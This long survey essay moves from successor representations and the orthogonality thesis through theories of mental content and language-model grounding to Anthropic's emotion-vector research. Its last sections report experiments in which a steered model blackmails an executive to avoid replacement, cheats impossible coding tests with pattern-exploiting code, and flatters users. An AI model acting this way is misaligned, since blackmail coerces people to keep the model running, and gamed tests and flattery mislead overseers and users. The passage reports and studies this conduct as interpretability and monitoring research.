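Suppose the agent can go from B to either C or D. It learned to go to C when the reward was 10 at C and zero at D, so from A it expects 0.81 of a visit to C and none to D. The reward at D then rises to 20. Going to D would now make A worth 0.81 × 20 = 16.2, but the agent still calculates 8.1 from its stored visits. If another route from A were worth 10, the agent would take it and never reach B, where it would correctly choose D because D is only one step away.

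Lehnert, Tellex and Littman (2017), in *Advantages and Limitations of using Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, found the same problem when they compared an agent that used successor features with one that stored values in a 10 × 10 grid. When they moved the goal by one cell, the successor agent lost much less performance. It also did better when they moved the goal from corner to corner, reaching it in 34.5 steps on average, compared with 99.5 for the other agent. But in that experiment both agents went back to almost entirely random exploration each time the goal moved, which made them rely less on the old policy. In another test, the successor agent made a random move 30% of the time throughout. It learned to reach the first corner, but after the goal moved it hit the 200-step limit. Lehnert and colleagues conclude that stored visits can give an agent a starting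 point for a new task, but it still has to adjust them to the new best policy.

Storing expected visits for several policies partly solves this problem. The agent can then evaluate each policy under the new reward and take the action with the highest value under any of them. *Disentangled Cumulants Help Successor Representations Transfer to New Tasks* (2019) describes this method, which is called *generalised policy improvement*. The agent in the example would calculate 16.2 for A if it had once learned to go to D for some other reason, but it would make the same mistake as before if none of its stored policies led to D.

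The three kinds of agent therefore respond differently once they have learned about a change at the place where it happened:

| What the agent stores | Reward changes, best route stays the same | Connections between states change | Reward changes, best route changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model and rewards | Adjusts at once | Adjusts at once | Adjusts at once |
| Values | Has to relearn | Has to relearn | Has to relearn |
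| Expected visits and rewards | Adjusts at once | Has to relearn | Has to relearn |

### How people adjust to new rewards and new routes

In 2017, Ida Momennejad and her colleagues used these differences to investigate what people store. *Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control* explains that researchers had traditionally taken both adjustment to new rewards and adjustment to new routes as signs of planning with a world model. If people store a successor representation, they should adjust to new rewards more easily than to new routes.

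In each of 20 games, people watched two sequences of three images, and each sequence ended in a different reward. They then saw the sequences again, starting from the second image. In eight games, the rewards had changed places. In another eight, the third images had changed places, so each second image led to the ending of the other sequence. Nothing changed in the remaining four. People then rated which of the two first images they preferred. Both kinds of change reversed the right answer. To find it, people had to combine what they had just learned with what they remembered, because they hadn't seen the first images since the change.

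The 58 people in the analysis changed their preferences more after the rewards moved than after the routes changed. They also took longer to answer after a route change. A purely model-based learner would have adjusted equally to both changes, and a model-free learner would have adjusted to neither. A learner with only a successor representation would not have adjusted to new routes, but the people did to some extent. A mixture of model-based planning and a successor representation fitted the results best.

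A second experiment tested whether people were simply worse at learning about routes than about rewards. Momennejad and colleagues recruited 115 people online to play a game in which they chose their way through the rooms of a castle, and excluded 27 who had not learned the game. In one version, a large new reward changed the best choice in a middle room, much as the reward at D did in the example. People only had to learn about a reward, but fewer of them changed their first move than when a new reward left the best choice in the middle rooms unchanged. They did about as badly as people who had to learn a new route.

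This is good evidence that people's expectations about where their actions lead partly reflect earlier goals. But the mixture only summarises their behaviour, and several mechanisms could produce it. People might plan at the moment of choice, or they might replay memories beforehand to update the visits they expect. *Trial-by-trial learning of successor representations in human behavior* (Kahn, Bassett and Daw, 2025) reports that much behavioural and neural evidence suggests people and animals use successor representations, but that how they acquire them is still unknown.

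### The orthogonality thesis

An engineer can give a model-based agent a new goal by replacing its record of rewards. In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) makes a broader claim about possible minds. His *orthogonality thesis* is that, with some exceptions, how intelligent an agent is does not limit which *final* goals it could have, meaning goals that it pursues for their own sake. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. A highly intelligent machine's only final goal might, for example, be to count the grains of sand on a particular island.

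Bostrom allows some exceptions to his orthogonality thesis. A very simple system might not have enough memory for complicated goals, and an intelligent agent that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. He thinks Hume's view of motivation supports the thesis, because it implies that learning more facts cannot by itself give an agent new motives, but the thesis does not depend on Hume's view. Even if some moral beliefs did motivate whoever held them, a very intelligent agent might never form those beliefs, or might have other desires that override them.

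The thesis is about which agents are possible, and Bostrom says it does not imply that giving a superintelligent agent a chosen goal would be easy in practice. *Arguing Orthogonality, Published Form* goes further, arguing that if people can build human-level artificial intelligence at all, they can build it with an extremely broad range of goals. Neither claim establishes which goals a particular training method tends to produce, or whether a finished agent can exchange its goal for another.

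### What it costs to keep the goal replaceable

Beren Millidge makes the distinction explicit in *Orthogonality is Expensive*. He uses *orthogonality in design* to mean that engineers could build a general intelligence for any goal, and *orthogonality at runtime* to mean that a working system can switch between arbitrary goals. Orthogonality at runtime is a strong form of separability in operation. Orthogonality in design is weaker than separability in design, because it would be true even if engineers had to train a new agent from scratch for every goal.

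Millidge accepts that an agent's thinking can be separated from its goals, but argues that full separation takes a lot of computation. A fully divided agent has a world model, a planner and a reward function, and an engineer can replace any of them, but the agent has to plan at every step. A trained policy does most of that planning during training, so each decision takes little computation, but the agent is less flexible.

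Whether training a policy is better than planning depends on how often the goal changes. Suppose planning takes 100 units of computation per decision, while a trained policy takes 1 unit per decision plus 50,000 units of training for each new goal. The policy saves 99 units per decision, so it makes up for its training after about 505 decisions. It would suit a robot that cleans the same flat all year, but a robot that receives a new task every hundred decisions should plan instead.

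The second drawback is that an agent that might receive any goal has to keep facts that its present goal does not require. *Visual processing in context of reinforcement learning* (2022) describes a grid in which moving right is always best. An agent that only has to maximise reward there can treat every position as the same. If a new task requires it to step left in one particular column, this representation is useless because it does not distinguish the columns. A representation that predicts future rewards does distinguish them, so the agent can reuse it. In Jin and colleagues' related result on reward-free exploration, leaving the goal open multiplied the exploration needed by roughly the number of states.

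Millidge concludes that complete separation is one end of a range, and that we should not treat it as the default or the ideal. That seems right for agents with narrow jobs. Even designers who build explicit world models leave things out, and *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) says a model need only capture the properties relevant to its purpose.

Some commenters point out that the orthogonality thesis was only about what is possible, so Millidge's argument doesn't refute it. He largely agrees. Another commenter observes that large models trained on broad data already have a limited orthogonality at runtime, because they can pursue most goals that a person might plausibly have. This is a better reply because it suggests that one expensive round of training can serve many goals, though the range would still depend on the training data. A further commenter concludes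 that a system trained to chat will be easy to direct towards friendly conversation and hard to direct towards seeking power, while the opposite may hold for one trained to win long games.

The most serious challenge to Millidge's argument is that an agent that can handle many goals may have to learn a general model of its environment anyway. If so, leaving the model out of the design saves less than it seems to.

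### Recovering a world model from a policy

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that if an agent performs well enough on a sufficiently varied set of goals with several steps, its policy contains the information needed to reconstruct a world model, however engineers built or trained the agent. Rodney Brooks had proposed in 1991 that the world is its own best model, and that intelligent behaviour could arise without any explicit representation of it. The 2025 result limits what such an agent can do without learning how the world works.

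The agents in the proof receive a goal as an input and choose actions to achieve it. A goal can be a sequence of sub-goals, such as reaching the hall and then docking with the charger, or a choice between sequences. Its *depth*, *n*, is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence. For every goal up to depth *n*, the agent's probability of success must be at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent. If the best agent would succeed 80% of the time and δ is 0.1, this agent must succeed at least 72% of the time.

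An experimenter can recover the model by giving the agent goals that offer two incompatible ways to succeed and observing which one it pursues. Suppose the household robot's kitchen door opens on 80% of pushes. The robot can succeed by turning left and then having the door open at least 8 times in 10 pushes, or by turning right and then having it open fewer than 8 times. The chance of at least 8 openings is about 68%, so a competent robot turns left. If the experimenter raises the threshold to 9, the chance falls to about 38% and the robot turns right. From this switch, the experimenter can infer that the door opens on roughly 80% of pushes. The experimenter needs to see only the robot's first move for each goal, and can repeat the procedure for every state and action.

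Richens and colleagues prove that the error in each recovered probability *P* is at most

√[ 2*P*(1 − *P*) ÷ ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) ]

For the door, *P* is 0.8. If the robot can handle goals of depth 101 and δ is 0.1, the error is at most 0.06. At depth 11, the limit rises to about 0.19. A robot with δ at 0.9, which may succeed only a tenth as often as the best agent, would need to handle goals of depth 901 to guarantee the same limit of 0.06. Long goals therefore require an agent to have accurate knowledge, even if it usually fails at them. The agent can still be ignorant of very rare events, because a small absolute error can be many times larger than a tiny probability.

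This procedure avoids the ambiguity in the umbrella example because the experimenter sets the goal and assumes the agent is good at achieving it. Richens and colleagues explain that planning derives a policy from a world model and a goal, inverse reinforcement learning infers a goal from a policy and a world model, and their method infers a world model from a policy and a goal.

The result requires goals with more than one step. Richens and colleagues also prove that nothing about the probabilities can be recovered from an agent that is optimal only for goals it must achieve with its next action. Such an agent needs to know whether pushing or pulling is more likely to open the door, but not how likely either is.

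The other conditions are strict. The environment must have a finite number of states and at least two actions, its transition probabilities must stay fixed, and the agent must be able to reach any state from any other. The agent must also observe the full state, which rules out the robot that does not know which room its charger is in. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) claims to remove that last restriction.

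In practice, agents may not need to be as competent as the theorem requires. In an experiment with 20 states and 5 actions, every agent that Richens and colleagues trained failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about these agents. A simplified version of the method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, and the error fell as the agents learned to handle deeper goals.

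Richens and colleagues conclude that agents must learn a world model to generalise to long tasks, even when their training is model-free. This answers the part of Millidge's argument about discarding information, at least for general agents, but not the part about planning, because a policy can contain the information and still choose each action with little computation.

The theorem also does not show that the model is a separate part of the agent. It shows that the policy contains the information, but not that the agent uses it to plan. The proof assumes that the agents take their goals as inputs, so it does not explain how training produces an agent whose goal can change. An engineer could extract a model of the flat from the robot's choices and use it to check the robot's plans or give it to a new planner, but still find no separate model inside the robot to replace.

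Adapting to a new environment takes more knowledge than adapting to a new goal. Suppose a hall light and an alarm always come on together. A robot can pursue any goal in that flat without knowing whether the light triggers the alarm or the alarm triggers the light. But if somebody removes the bulb, the robot can predict whether the alarm will still sound only if it knows which triggers which. In earlier work, Richens and Everitt showed that an agent able to adapt to enough changes of this kind must have learned a causal model.

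## Whether knowledge can have meaning without goals

An experimenter who infers an 80% probability from the household robot's choices assumes that the probability is about the kitchen door. Philosophers use the term *content* for what an internal state is about, and they disagree over what determines it. If content always depends partly on what the agent wants, then knowledge depends on goals in every agent, however engineers build it.

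Any answer has to allow for mistakes. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, someone glimpses crumpled paper blowing down the street and takes it for a cat. The paper caused her brain state, but the state is about cats, so she is wrong. If a state were about whatever caused it, hers would be about paper and she would be right.

### Correlation, inference and resemblance

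Some theories try to explain content without mentioning purposes. In the simplest, a state is about whatever it reliably correlates with, as smoke correlates with fire. Suppose the robot has an internal signal that turns on when the hall door is open, but also when bright sunlight falls on the shut door. The signal correlates best with "the door is open or sunlit". If that is its content, the robot makes no mistake when it drives into the shut, sunlit door.

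Jerry Fodor tried to solve this problem without appealing to functions. On his account, the signal is about open doors if sunlight triggers it only because open doors do, and open doors would still trigger it if sunlight did not. This works if the robot recognises open doors but sometimes mistakes sunlight for one. But if the signal responds to brightness, open doors and sunlight trigger it for the same reason. The signal is then about brightness, and the collision again involves no error.

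*Inferential role semantics* ties content to the inferences an agent makes. It works well for "and", because a robot has all it needs to use the word correctly if it can infer "the door is open" and "the light is on" from "the door is open and the light is on", and can also reason in the other direction. The theory has more trouble with "door". Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) point out in *The Vector Grounding Problem* that indefinitely many networks of representations are coherent, so something else must pick out the ones that fit our world. If an engineer swapped "left" and "right" everywhere in the robot's map and rules, its inferences would work as well as before. The theory also has trouble explaining mistakes. If the robot infers that every shut door is locked, this inference helps determine what "shut" means to it, so it is unclear whether the robot is wrong.

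On one theory, a thing represents something else by resembling it, as a map does. A street plan represents a town because distances on the paper match distances between places. In a rat's brain, cells that respond to neighbouring places have strong connections with each other, so the network resembles the rat's surroundings. But resemblance alone isn't enough for representation, because it can occur by chance. In *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, Iwan Williams (2025) imagines a frog whose brain activity happens to match the distances between asteroids in a distant galaxy, but doesn't represent them. Resemblance alone can't explain error either. A plan of a flat with the bedroom on the wrong side accurately matches some other flat, so resemblance doesn't explain why it is a mistaken plan of this one.

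Williams argues that a resemblance gives a state content only if the system uses it and succeeds at some task because of how close the resemblance is. Cracks in a ceiling that happen to match the streets of Kraków represent nothing, because nobody uses them. If a tourist copied them and found her way around the city with the copy, her success would depend on the match, and a misplaced street would be an error because it would send her the wrong way. This account explains why a chance resemblance has no content and how a representation can be wrong, but it must then specify what the task is and what counts as success.

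### What a state is for

*Teleosemantics*, which Ruth Millikan and Fred Dretske helped to develop, ties a state's content to its function. In most versions, a thing's function is what natural selection or a similar process selected it to do. A pineal gland's function is to secrete melatonin, even if disease stops it. Similarly, a state's function can be to indicate that a door is open, even when it fails to do so.

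David Papineau's *Teleosemantics* (2016) applies this idea to monkeys' alarm calls, using Millikan's distinction between the producer of a signal and its consumer. The consumers' behaviour determines what a call means. If a call makes other monkeys climb trees, and climbing helps them survive when a leopard is near, the call is true when there is a leopard and false otherwise.

Dretske and Papineau both allow that functions can also come from learning. Training strengthened the robot's signal because it guided the robot through open doors, whereas the robot collided with shut doors when sunlight on them triggered the signal. The signal therefore has the function of indicating open doors, and it misrepresents a shut door when sunlight triggers it.

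The standard test case is a frog that snaps at any small, dark, moving thing, including a pellet that a scientist throws past it. The frog's ancestors survived because what they caught was nutritious, not because it was dark. Nicholas Shea therefore describes the frog's task as catching flies or nutritious objects, so snapping at the pellet is an error. Karen Neander, also a teleosemanticist, says the frog represents a "small, dark, moving thing", because this is what its visual system detects. On her view, the frog sees the pellet correctly but is unlucky.

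Even if Shea is right, it is unclear whether the frog's state means "fly" or "food", since the flies its ancestors caught were both. PhilPapers' *Teleological accounts of mental content* describes such indeterminacy as the main objection to teleosemantics. How much it matters depends on the theory's scope. Justine Kingsbury notes that some teleosemantic theories cover only very basic representations, while others extend to beliefs and desires. Nothing the frog does requires it to distinguish flies from food. But a woman can believe there is a fly in her soup without believing there is food in it, so a theory of belief has to distinguish the two meanings.

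A creature with no past is a harder case. In one thought experiment, lightning strikes a swamp and by coincidence produces an exact physical copy of a human being. *Swampman, Etiology, and Content* describes the common intuition that this "Swampman" has thoughts. Teleosemantics seems to imply that he has none, because nothing selected his internal states. According to *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026), Shea accepts that Swampman's states would have no settled content at first, but thinks they could gain it as he interacts with the world and learns from success and failure.

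The equivalent for a machine is a random number generator that happens to produce the same network as the robot's training did. The two robots would pass and fail the same tests, but only the trained one would have a map with content. An engineer can ignore this difference when predicting what the robots will do, but needs their history to explain why the signal suits doors so well, since the only explanation for the random network is luck.

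*The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) argues that teleosemantics explains which content a state has in a system that already uses its states in the right way, but not how such a system first arises. For example, an engineer could not use the theory to determine when during training a randomly initialized network begins to represent anything.

### Beliefs that make actions succeed

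In 1927, Frank Ramsey suggested defining a belief by the conditions under which acting on it is useful. A chicken that avoids a certain kind of caterpillar benefits only if those caterpillars are poisonous, so in Ramsey's sense it believes they are. J. T. Whyte developed this idea into *success semantics*, in which a belief's content is the condition that guarantees that acting on the belief will satisfy the agent's desires.

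This makes belief depend on desire, but not on any particular desire, because Whyte's condition covers every desire the belief might combine with. A robot that wants to charge and a robot that wants to clean the hall both succeed by driving through the door if it is open, so "the door is open" has the same content for both. An engineer can therefore swap one goal for the other without changing what the map means.

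The theory can also allow for knowledge that nobody uses. The robot may have recorded the position of a book it will never fetch. The record still has content because, if it was accurate and the owner asked for the book, the robot would find the book by going to that position. The cracks in the ceiling lack content because no agent has any tendency to act on them. Swampman's beliefs have content from the start if he has desires, because content depends on what his actions would achieve rather than on his past.

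To avoid circularity, the theory needs an account of desire that does not rely on belief. For basic desires such as hunger, Whyte uses two effects of satisfying the desire. Satisfaction typically ends the desire, and it also makes the agent more likely to act the same way the next time it has that desire. He needs the second effect because a punch in the stomach can also end hunger, but it does not make the agent more likely to seek another punch when hungry. He explains other desires through beliefs whose content depends on basic desires, and Jake Chandler objects to this step.

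Uncertain beliefs cause more trouble for success semantics. In an example from *Success Semantics and Partial Belief* (2014), Ida is 50% sure of some claim, say, that it will rain. She accepts a bet that pays her $500 if it stays dry and costs her nothing otherwise. Her action succeeds only if it stays dry, so the theory seems to imply that she believes it will stay dry. A defender could look at what Ida would do if she were certain of rain, but would then have to identify that certainty without mentioning its content.

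An action can also fail when the belief behind it is true. If a wheel comes off in the doorway, the robot won't reach its charger even though the door is open. Either "the door is open" also means that the wheels will stay on, which is absurd, or the guarantee of success has to cover all the agent's beliefs together, including many it has never considered. In *Still Unsuccessful*, González de Prado Salas (2018) argues that later revisions of the theory do not solve its problems.

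### Meaning for a living system

*Enactivism*, which Francisco Varela and Evan Thompson helped to develop, ties meaning to life. A bacterium that swims towards sugar constantly rebuilds itself from the materials around it, and it dies if it stops. Sugar would have the same chemistry without organisms, but it is food only for an organism that needs it. Ezequiel Di Paolo added that self-maintenance alone distinguishes only between living and dying. For things to be better or worse for an organism, it must also detect when it is getting closer to danger and adjust in time.

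Many enactivists deny that such simple organisms have internal representations, so their claim is about what things mean to an organism rather than the content of its internal states. On their view, a pellet is useless to the frog because the frog cannot live on it, Swampman's surroundings mean something to him as soon as he has to breathe, and a map means nothing until a living being uses it.

The household robot fails this test even though it seeks its charger, because it does not build or repair itself and engineers chose what it needs. The bacterium did not choose its needs either, since evolution supplied them. Enactivists can reply that the bacterium dies if its needs go unmet, while a robot with a dead battery waits for someone to charge it. This difference is real and may explain why things matter to living beings. But it does little to show that the robot's map is not about the flat,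 because an inaccurate map would mislead the robot whether or not it had anything to lose.

### Function, goal and feeling

These theories are easier to assess if we separate three claims that people often treat as one: that content needs a function, that it needs a goal of the system's own, and that it needs feeling.

The problem of error supports at most the claim about function. A smoke alarm that goes off over burnt toast gives a false alarm because its makers designed it to detect fires, though it has no aims and feels nothing. One could object that the alarm's content comes from its makers' intentions. This objection doesn't apply to cells in the visual cortex, because natural selection gave them the function of detecting edges without anyone intending it. These cells can still fire when no edge is present, and no single cell has a goal.

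Success semantics supports the stronger claim that beliefs need desires to combine with. But the desires need not originate in the system, so an engineer who gives a robot a goal may supply everything the theory requires. Of the theories considered here, only enactivism requires the goal to be the system's own.

The argument that meaning requires feeling often starts from the frog. Biological function does not settle whether the frog's internal state is about flies or food, yet a woman thinking of a fly seems to know immediately that she is not thinking of food in general. Some philosophers conclude that conscious experience determines what thoughts are about. However, the woman still believes that flies have six legs when she is in dreamless sleep. These philosophers can reply that this counts as a belief only because she could wake up and think it. Even if they are right, their argument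 shows that meaning requires consciousness, not emotion, since a person can think about a fly calmly. Emotion may help an agent select relevant facts, but what makes its representations of those facts about anything is a separate question.

### Language models trained on text

A language model trained only on text has no direct contact with what the text is about. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller (2020) compare such a model to a clever octopus that taps an undersea cable between two islands. The octopus learns which signals tend to follow which, then breaks the cable and sends one islander replies much like those he used to receive. They think the octopus doesn't understand the messages, because it can't connect the signal for "coconut" to coconuts.

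Coelho Mollo and Millière disagree, and the final version of *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026) defends a teleosemantic answer. It argues that a model's internal state is about something in the world if it carries information about that thing and selection gave it the function of doing so.

The information can be indirect. Most people have never been near enriched uranium but can think about it because others have told them about it. Similarly, a model learns from text by people who have dealt with the world. Critics can reply that someone who reads about uranium already knows metal and heat firsthand, while everything a model learns is secondhand. In a later blog post, Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that this is a substantial difference. A model can still meet their first condition, though, because information can pass through a long chain.

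Selection is a harder condition to meet. In *pretraining*, a model learns to predict the next token in existing text. Williams imagines that Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków and hardly anyone hears about it. "Warsaw" would still be the most likely next word after "the capital of Poland is", so pretraining would reward that prediction even though the statement would be false. Williams concludes that the task of a model with only this training is to predict text.

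In further training, people rank the model's answers by standards such as honesty and helpfulness. A second network learns to predict their rankings, and the model learns to produce answers that this network scores highly. Williams, like Coelho Mollo and Millière, thinks this can give the model the task of producing true answers, in which case "Warsaw" would now be an error.

This argument has a problem like the one in the frog example, because people reward answers they believe are true. If they all thought Sydney was the capital of Australia, training would favour "Sydney", so the model's task might be to say what its raters accept. Coelho Mollo and Millière can reply that when raters check the facts, an answer's truth helps explain why they reward it. This reply is stronger for facts that raters check than for those they judge by plausibility. If a computer instead rewards a model's code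 for running correctly, the reward does not depend on anyone's opinion of the result.

The model's overall task does not settle what its internal states are about. As Williams points out, even a model that only predicts text might represent a country's true capital as a step towards predicting what someone with poor geography would write, or it might represent only which names tend to occur together. He suggests testing cases where the two differ, such as Australia, whose name may occur more often with Sydney than with Canberra. Researchers would shift the model's internal activity towards the true pairs or towards the common pairs, and see which change improved its predictions more.

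Existing experiments come close to this test. Williams describes work by Merullo and colleagues, who extracted the change in a model's activity that turned "Poland" into "Warsaw". Adding it elsewhere could turn "China" into "Beijing", though it had no effect in 37% of cases. This suggests that the model uses the relation, but the relation could be between places or only between their names. Chen and colleagues moved a model's representations of cities away from the cities' actual coordinates, and it became worse at naming the countries they were in. They did not compare this with the effect of disrupting patterns of word use. They also scored the answers by whether they were true, although their models had only learned to predict text.

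Board games provide better evidence that prediction alone can be enough for meaning. Researchers trained a network only on written records of moves in the game Othello, and it developed an internal representation of the board that it used to predict legal moves. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that learning to predict text can select for states about the board, because tracking the board improves the predictions. They make this argument more tentatively than their argument about further training. Othello is an unusually favourable case because fixed rules determine which moves are legal, whereas no comparable rules determine what people will write about Poland.

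On the teleosemantic view, adding a camera or a body does not by itself give content to a model's states. A network that learns only to match pictures with captions may still lack the right function. A language model that passes commands to a robot gains that function only if the robot's success or failure affects the model's training. In their blog post, Coelho Mollo and Millière contrast such systems with recent robot models that learn from images, language and movements together, and whose training selects some internal states because they help the robot act successfully.

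Other philosophers think this sets the standard too low. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that theories tying meaning to the outside world often require embodied action, participation in a community or inquiry aimed at truth, and that predicting text involves none of these. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, agrees with Coelho Mollo and Millière that the connection to things in the world is the relevant kind of grounding, but argues that the problem remains unsolved. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) asks what such a connection achieves if it is not evidence of understanding. One answer is that it would let a model's internal states be true or false of the world, whether or not the model understood them.

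A function could also come from how people use a model now rather than from its training. The same network might then represent cities when a traveller uses it as an atlas, and patterns of words when a linguist uses it to study how people write. This view suits researchers who want to explain how a model performs its current tasks, and it means the randomly generated copy of the robot's network gains content as soon as somebody uses it. The drawback is that a state's content could change without any change in the network.

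These functions don't have to be the model's own goals, since trainers or users can choose the task. If the teleosemantic argument is right, a language model can have states about the world without wanting anything. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that some of the content of these states may be partly or wholly alien to humans, because models learn under such unusual conditions. Researchers looking for a model's beliefs could then find a state that tracks something real and helps the model succeed, but that no human word describes exactly.

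## Emotion concepts and preferences inside language models

Some states inside a language model do match human words, including words for emotions. In April 2026, researchers at Anthropic reported that they had found states matching emotion words in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and could alter its behaviour by changing them. They say the model has *functional emotions*, meaning emotion-like behaviour caused by internal representations of emotion concepts, but they do not claim that it feels anything.

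### From stories to emotion vectors

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) began with 171 emotion words, such as "happy", "calm" and "desperate". For each word, the model wrote 12 short stories on each of 100 topics. The stories had to convey the emotion through actions, bodily sensations and dialogue, without using the word or a direct synonym. The researchers then recorded the model's internal activity on each story and averaged it from the 50th token onwards, by which point the emotion should be clear.

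An *emotion vector* is the average for one emotion minus the average across all emotions. The subtraction removes what the stories have in common, but some variation unrelated to emotion can remain. To reduce it, the researchers ran emotionally neutral dialogues through the model, found the directions that accounted for half the variation in its activity, and removed those directions from every emotion vector.

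Suppose the model's activity consisted of only two numbers. If the desperate stories averaged (9, 7) and all the stories together averaged (4, 2), the difference would be (5, 5). If neutral dialogues varied only in the second number, removing that variation would leave (5, 0) as the vector for "desperate".

The vectors respond to more than emotional words. In one test, a user says they feel great after taking Tylenol and asks for help getting more. When the dose in the message rises from 1,000 to 8,000 milligrams, the "terrified" vector becomes more active in the model's later layers, even though the user still sounds cheerful. The response depends on what the model has learned about dangerous doses, much as the household robot's fear depended on how likely it estimated it was to run out of charge.

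### Raising and lowering a preference

To measure the model's preferences, Sofroniew and colleagues listed 64 activities and asked it to choose between two at a time. Each pair appeared in both orders, giving 64 × 63 = 4,032 questions. They converted the answers into Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players by their results against each other. The rating was 2465 for being trusted with something important to someone, 1374 for formatting data into tables, and 583 for helping to defraud elderly people of their savings.

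They also asked the model how it would feel about each activity, and measured how strongly each emotion vector activated on the words describing the activity. Across the activities, the correlation between activation and the ratings was 0.71 for the "blissful" vector and −0.74 for the "hostile" vector.

To test for causation, the researchers divided the activities into two equal groups and added an emotion vector to the model's activations on the words describing one group. "Blissful" raised the ratings of those activities by 212 points on average, and "hostile" lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, the model would choose a steered activity over an unsteered one that had started with the same rating about 77% of the time with "blissful" and 15% with "hostile". Across 35 vectors, the effect of steering with a vector closely followed that vector's original correlation with preference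 (*r* = 0.85).

These ratings show that the vectors influence the model's choices, but not whether they do so by changing its values or its beliefs. Adding the "hostile" vector to the words "format data into tables" might make the model like the task less. Or it might make the model represent the task as hostile, while its dislike of hostility stays the same. *Emotions Where Art Thou* (2025) gives some reason to take the second explanation seriously. In three other models, steering changed which emotion the model attributed to a text, usually with over 80% success and with little change to the rest of the text's meaning.

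### Blackmail, cheating and flattery

Sofroniew and colleagues next steered the model in situations where it might behave badly. In one, it plays Alex, an email assistant at a fictional company. Alex learns from emails that another AI system will soon replace it, and that the executive in charge of the replacement is having an affair. The researchers used an early snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5 because the final version was too likely to recognise the scenario as a test.

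In another situation, the model has to write code that passes a set of tests, but no honest solution can pass them all. One task asks for a function that adds up a list of numbers faster than the programming language allows. The model can say that the time limit is unrealistic, or it can cheat with code that exploits a pattern in the test lists and gives wrong sums for other lists.

| Steering | Blackmail in the replacement scenario | Cheating on the list task |
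|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 30% |
| Towards "desperate" | 72% | 100% |
| Away from "desperate" | 0% | 0% |
| Towards "calm" | 0% | 0% |
| Away from "calm" | 66% | 100% |

All the steering in the table had a strength of 0.05, meaning the added vector was 5% as long as the model's typical activity at that layer. Across seven impossible coding tasks, the cheating rate rose from about 5% with strong steering away from "desperate" to about 70% with strong steering towards it. For "calm", the rate fell from about 65% to about 10%.

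Steering towards either "happy" or "sad" reduced blackmail, so the effects do not simply depend on how pleasant an emotion is. Moderate steering towards anger increased blackmail, but under strong steering the model revealed the affair to the whole company and so lost its leverage. Steering away from "nervous" also increased blackmail, and the model expressed fewer moral reservations.

On the list task, the model steered towards "desperate" cheated with no sign of emotion in its text. Both this model and the unsteered one first proposed the same correct solution, which failed. The unsteered model then treated the limit as too strict, while the steered one examined the test lists and found the pattern. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a summary of the research, suggests monitoring emotion vectors for early warning of bad behaviour. This example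 supports the idea, because someone reading only the model's text would have missed the cause of the cheating.

The flattery experiments measured *sycophancy*, a tendency to agree with people when they are wrong. Steering the model towards "happy", "loving" or "calm" increased sycophancy, and steering away from them reduced it but made the model harsher. When a user claimed that their paintings predicted the future, the unsteered model politely explained how people notice coincidences and forget misses. When steered towards "loving", the model called the paintings a gift and encouraged the user to paint hopeful scenes.

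So an intervention on an emotion concept changed what the model asserted about the world. The intervention may have changed the model's belief about the paintings, or only its willingness to contradict the user. *Psychological Steering in LLMs* (2025) reports similar side effects in other models, including more toxic language under induced anger and less resistance to false claims.

Emotion vectors do not work equally well in every model. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) found that steering moved internal measures of emotion in the expected direction in all nine small models it tested. However, a change in internal measures does not guarantee a change in behaviour. *Do LLMs "Feel"?* (2025) found that in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, steering made the model express happiness or surprise more than 92% of the time, but anger, sadness, fear or disgust less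 than 5% of the time. The paper suggests that safety training made the model resist negative emotions.

### No sign of a lasting emotional state

Sofroniew and colleagues found that Claude's emotion vectors mostly track whatever emotion is relevant to the next stretch of text. If the model writes a story about a frightened character, they track the character's fear. A person who receives terrible news is usually still sad a few minutes later, even while reading a cheerful sentence, but the researchers found no equivalent in Claude. The model uses one set of emotion vectors for whoever is speaking and a nearly independent set for the other speaker, so the vectors are not specific to Claude's own role.

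The researchers then looked for a lasting state directly. They trained a classifier to identify which of 15 emotions a speaker had, including when the speaker hid the emotion or talked about something else. It was right 39% of the time when the topic was neutral and 71–83% of the time in the other conditions, compared with 7% for guessing. But in ordinary documents, the passages that activated the classifier most had little emotional content, so it had probably learned quirks of the training dialogues.

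A lasting state could still exist in a form the classifier could not detect. The model can also use earlier text to activate the same emotion concept again at each step, which could keep its tone consistent without any stored mood. Such a system would differ from Scheutz's robot, whose mood was a number that carried over from one decision to the next.

### Emotions or concepts of emotions

The psychologists Goldenberg and Gross (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, argue that these findings fall short of functional emotion. For them, a functional emotion must involve interpreting situations flexibly and reorganising how information is processed, as emotions do in people, but it need not involve feelings, a body or facial expressions. When a person is frightened, for example, their attention narrows, their decisions speed up, and they become ready to escape. Goldenberg and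 Gross think Claude's vectors are learned concepts of emotions that only affect what the model produces, as any other feature of the context does.

They partly accept that Claude interprets situations, but object that each emotion in Claude has a consistent vector, whereas brain imaging shows that the same emotion in humans produces varying activity. This objection is fairly weak. Sofroniew and colleagues obtained each vector by averaging over 1,200 stories, which would produce a single direction even if individual cases varied a great deal. It is also unclear why a state's physical form should have to vary for the state to function as an emotion.

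The objection about reorganisation is stronger. Goldenberg and Gross point out that each pass through the network has a fixed structure, and they say the model shows no narrowing of attention, faster decisions or shift in motivation. But a fixed structure doesn't rule these out. The weight the model gives each earlier token depends on the text, and the model can write a long or short chain of reasoning before it acts. An emotion vector could affect both. The blackmail and cheating rates measure neither, so they can't show whether this kind of reorganisation happens.

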